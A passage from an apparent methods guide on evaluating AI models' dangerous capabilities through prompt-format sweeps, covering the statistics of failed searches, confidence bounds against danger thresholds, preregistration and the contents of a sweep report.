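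Private tests prevent the problem. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the US standards agency began a programme in August that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Its initial focus is image analysis, so it won't yet help with most of the tasks discussed here. Evaluators should also switch off internet access unless the task needs it, since a model may find the answers online.

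### What a failed search shows

Suppose 1% of all formats would reveal an ability, and an evaluator tests 300 formats chosen at random. The chance of missing the ability is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 random formats all fail, the evaluator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of formats would work. This assumes that the test detects every format that works. If noise makes it miss one in five, the chance of missing an ability that appears in 1% of formats rises from about 5% to 0.992³⁰⁰, or about 9%.

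Real sweeps are not random samples, because there is no list of all possible formats to draw from. For the same reason, "1% of formats" has no definite meaning. The formats in a sweep also overlap. An evaluator might build 300 formats by combining 10 languages with 30 layouts. If the ability depends only on the language, and one language in 100 would reveal it, the sweep amounts to 10 draws, not 300. Even with randomly chosen languages, the sweep would miss the ability about 90% of the time.

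A deliberately chosen format can also do much better than a random one, as with chess notation for GPT-3.5. The formula can't measure this advantage, so evaluators shouldn't attach a figure such as "95% confidence" to a claim about formats they didn't test.

Evaluators can make the narrower claim that, with this version of the model and these elicitation methods, none of the listed formats raised accuracy on this kind of question by more than a stated amount. That amount should be the upper end of a confidence interval, because a gain that isn't statistically significant may still be large. In one of Gringras's comparisons, open and multiple-choice scores differed by only 1 point, but the test had 10 questions and the interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

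An evaluator can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. The evaluator decides beforehand the largest difference that would be negligible, then checks whether the effect's whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points either way. One method of running the models lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to −0.3. The loss was statistically significant but negligible by that standard.

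To show that a model is below a danger threshold, an evaluator needs only an upper limit on its score. If the best format scores 58% on 400 held-out items, the 95% interval reaches about 63%, which is below a threshold of 70%. This limit applies only to the format that the evaluator took to the final test. Bad luck in the first round may have eliminated a better format, so to make a claim about the whole sweep, the evaluator also needs an upper limit for each discarded format, with a wider margin to allow for the number of formats.

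A failed search is more convincing if testers using the same procedure have found the hidden ability in a model such as Oak, whose performance depended on indentation, without knowing which model they were testing.

### What a report of a sweep should contain

Evaluators should write part of the report before the sweep begins. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends filing the goals, design and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository, then explaining any departures from the plan in the final report. Evaluators can still follow up a surprising result, but readers will know that the follow-up wasn't planned. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further and describes drafting the report of the results before testing starts.

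In addition to the prompts, settings and conversion programs, readers need:

- the claim under test, any danger threshold and the rule for stopping
- every format tried, including the failures, and the reason for trying it
- the winner's score on the items used to choose it and on the held-out items
- the four counts from the paired table, the confidence interval and the number of comparisons
- the default's score with the same attempts and the same help
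- the scoring rule, and how many verdicts changed when people read the replies
- refusals, unreadable replies and replies cut short, for each format
- the results on newly written items
- the largest gain the sweep could have missed, and the languages, scripts and layouts it left out

The evaluator should keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge. NIST suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can look for mistakes while the other tasks stay private.

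The main result for the 400-item example would fit in a few sentences: "We tried 50 formats on separate items and used the best one in the final test. It raised accuracy from 62% to 70%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 4 to 12 points. The model had one attempt at each question in each format, with no examples or hints. We read all 72 pairs of replies that were scored differently in the two formats and found no scoring errors. The gain on 400 newly written questions was 7 points."
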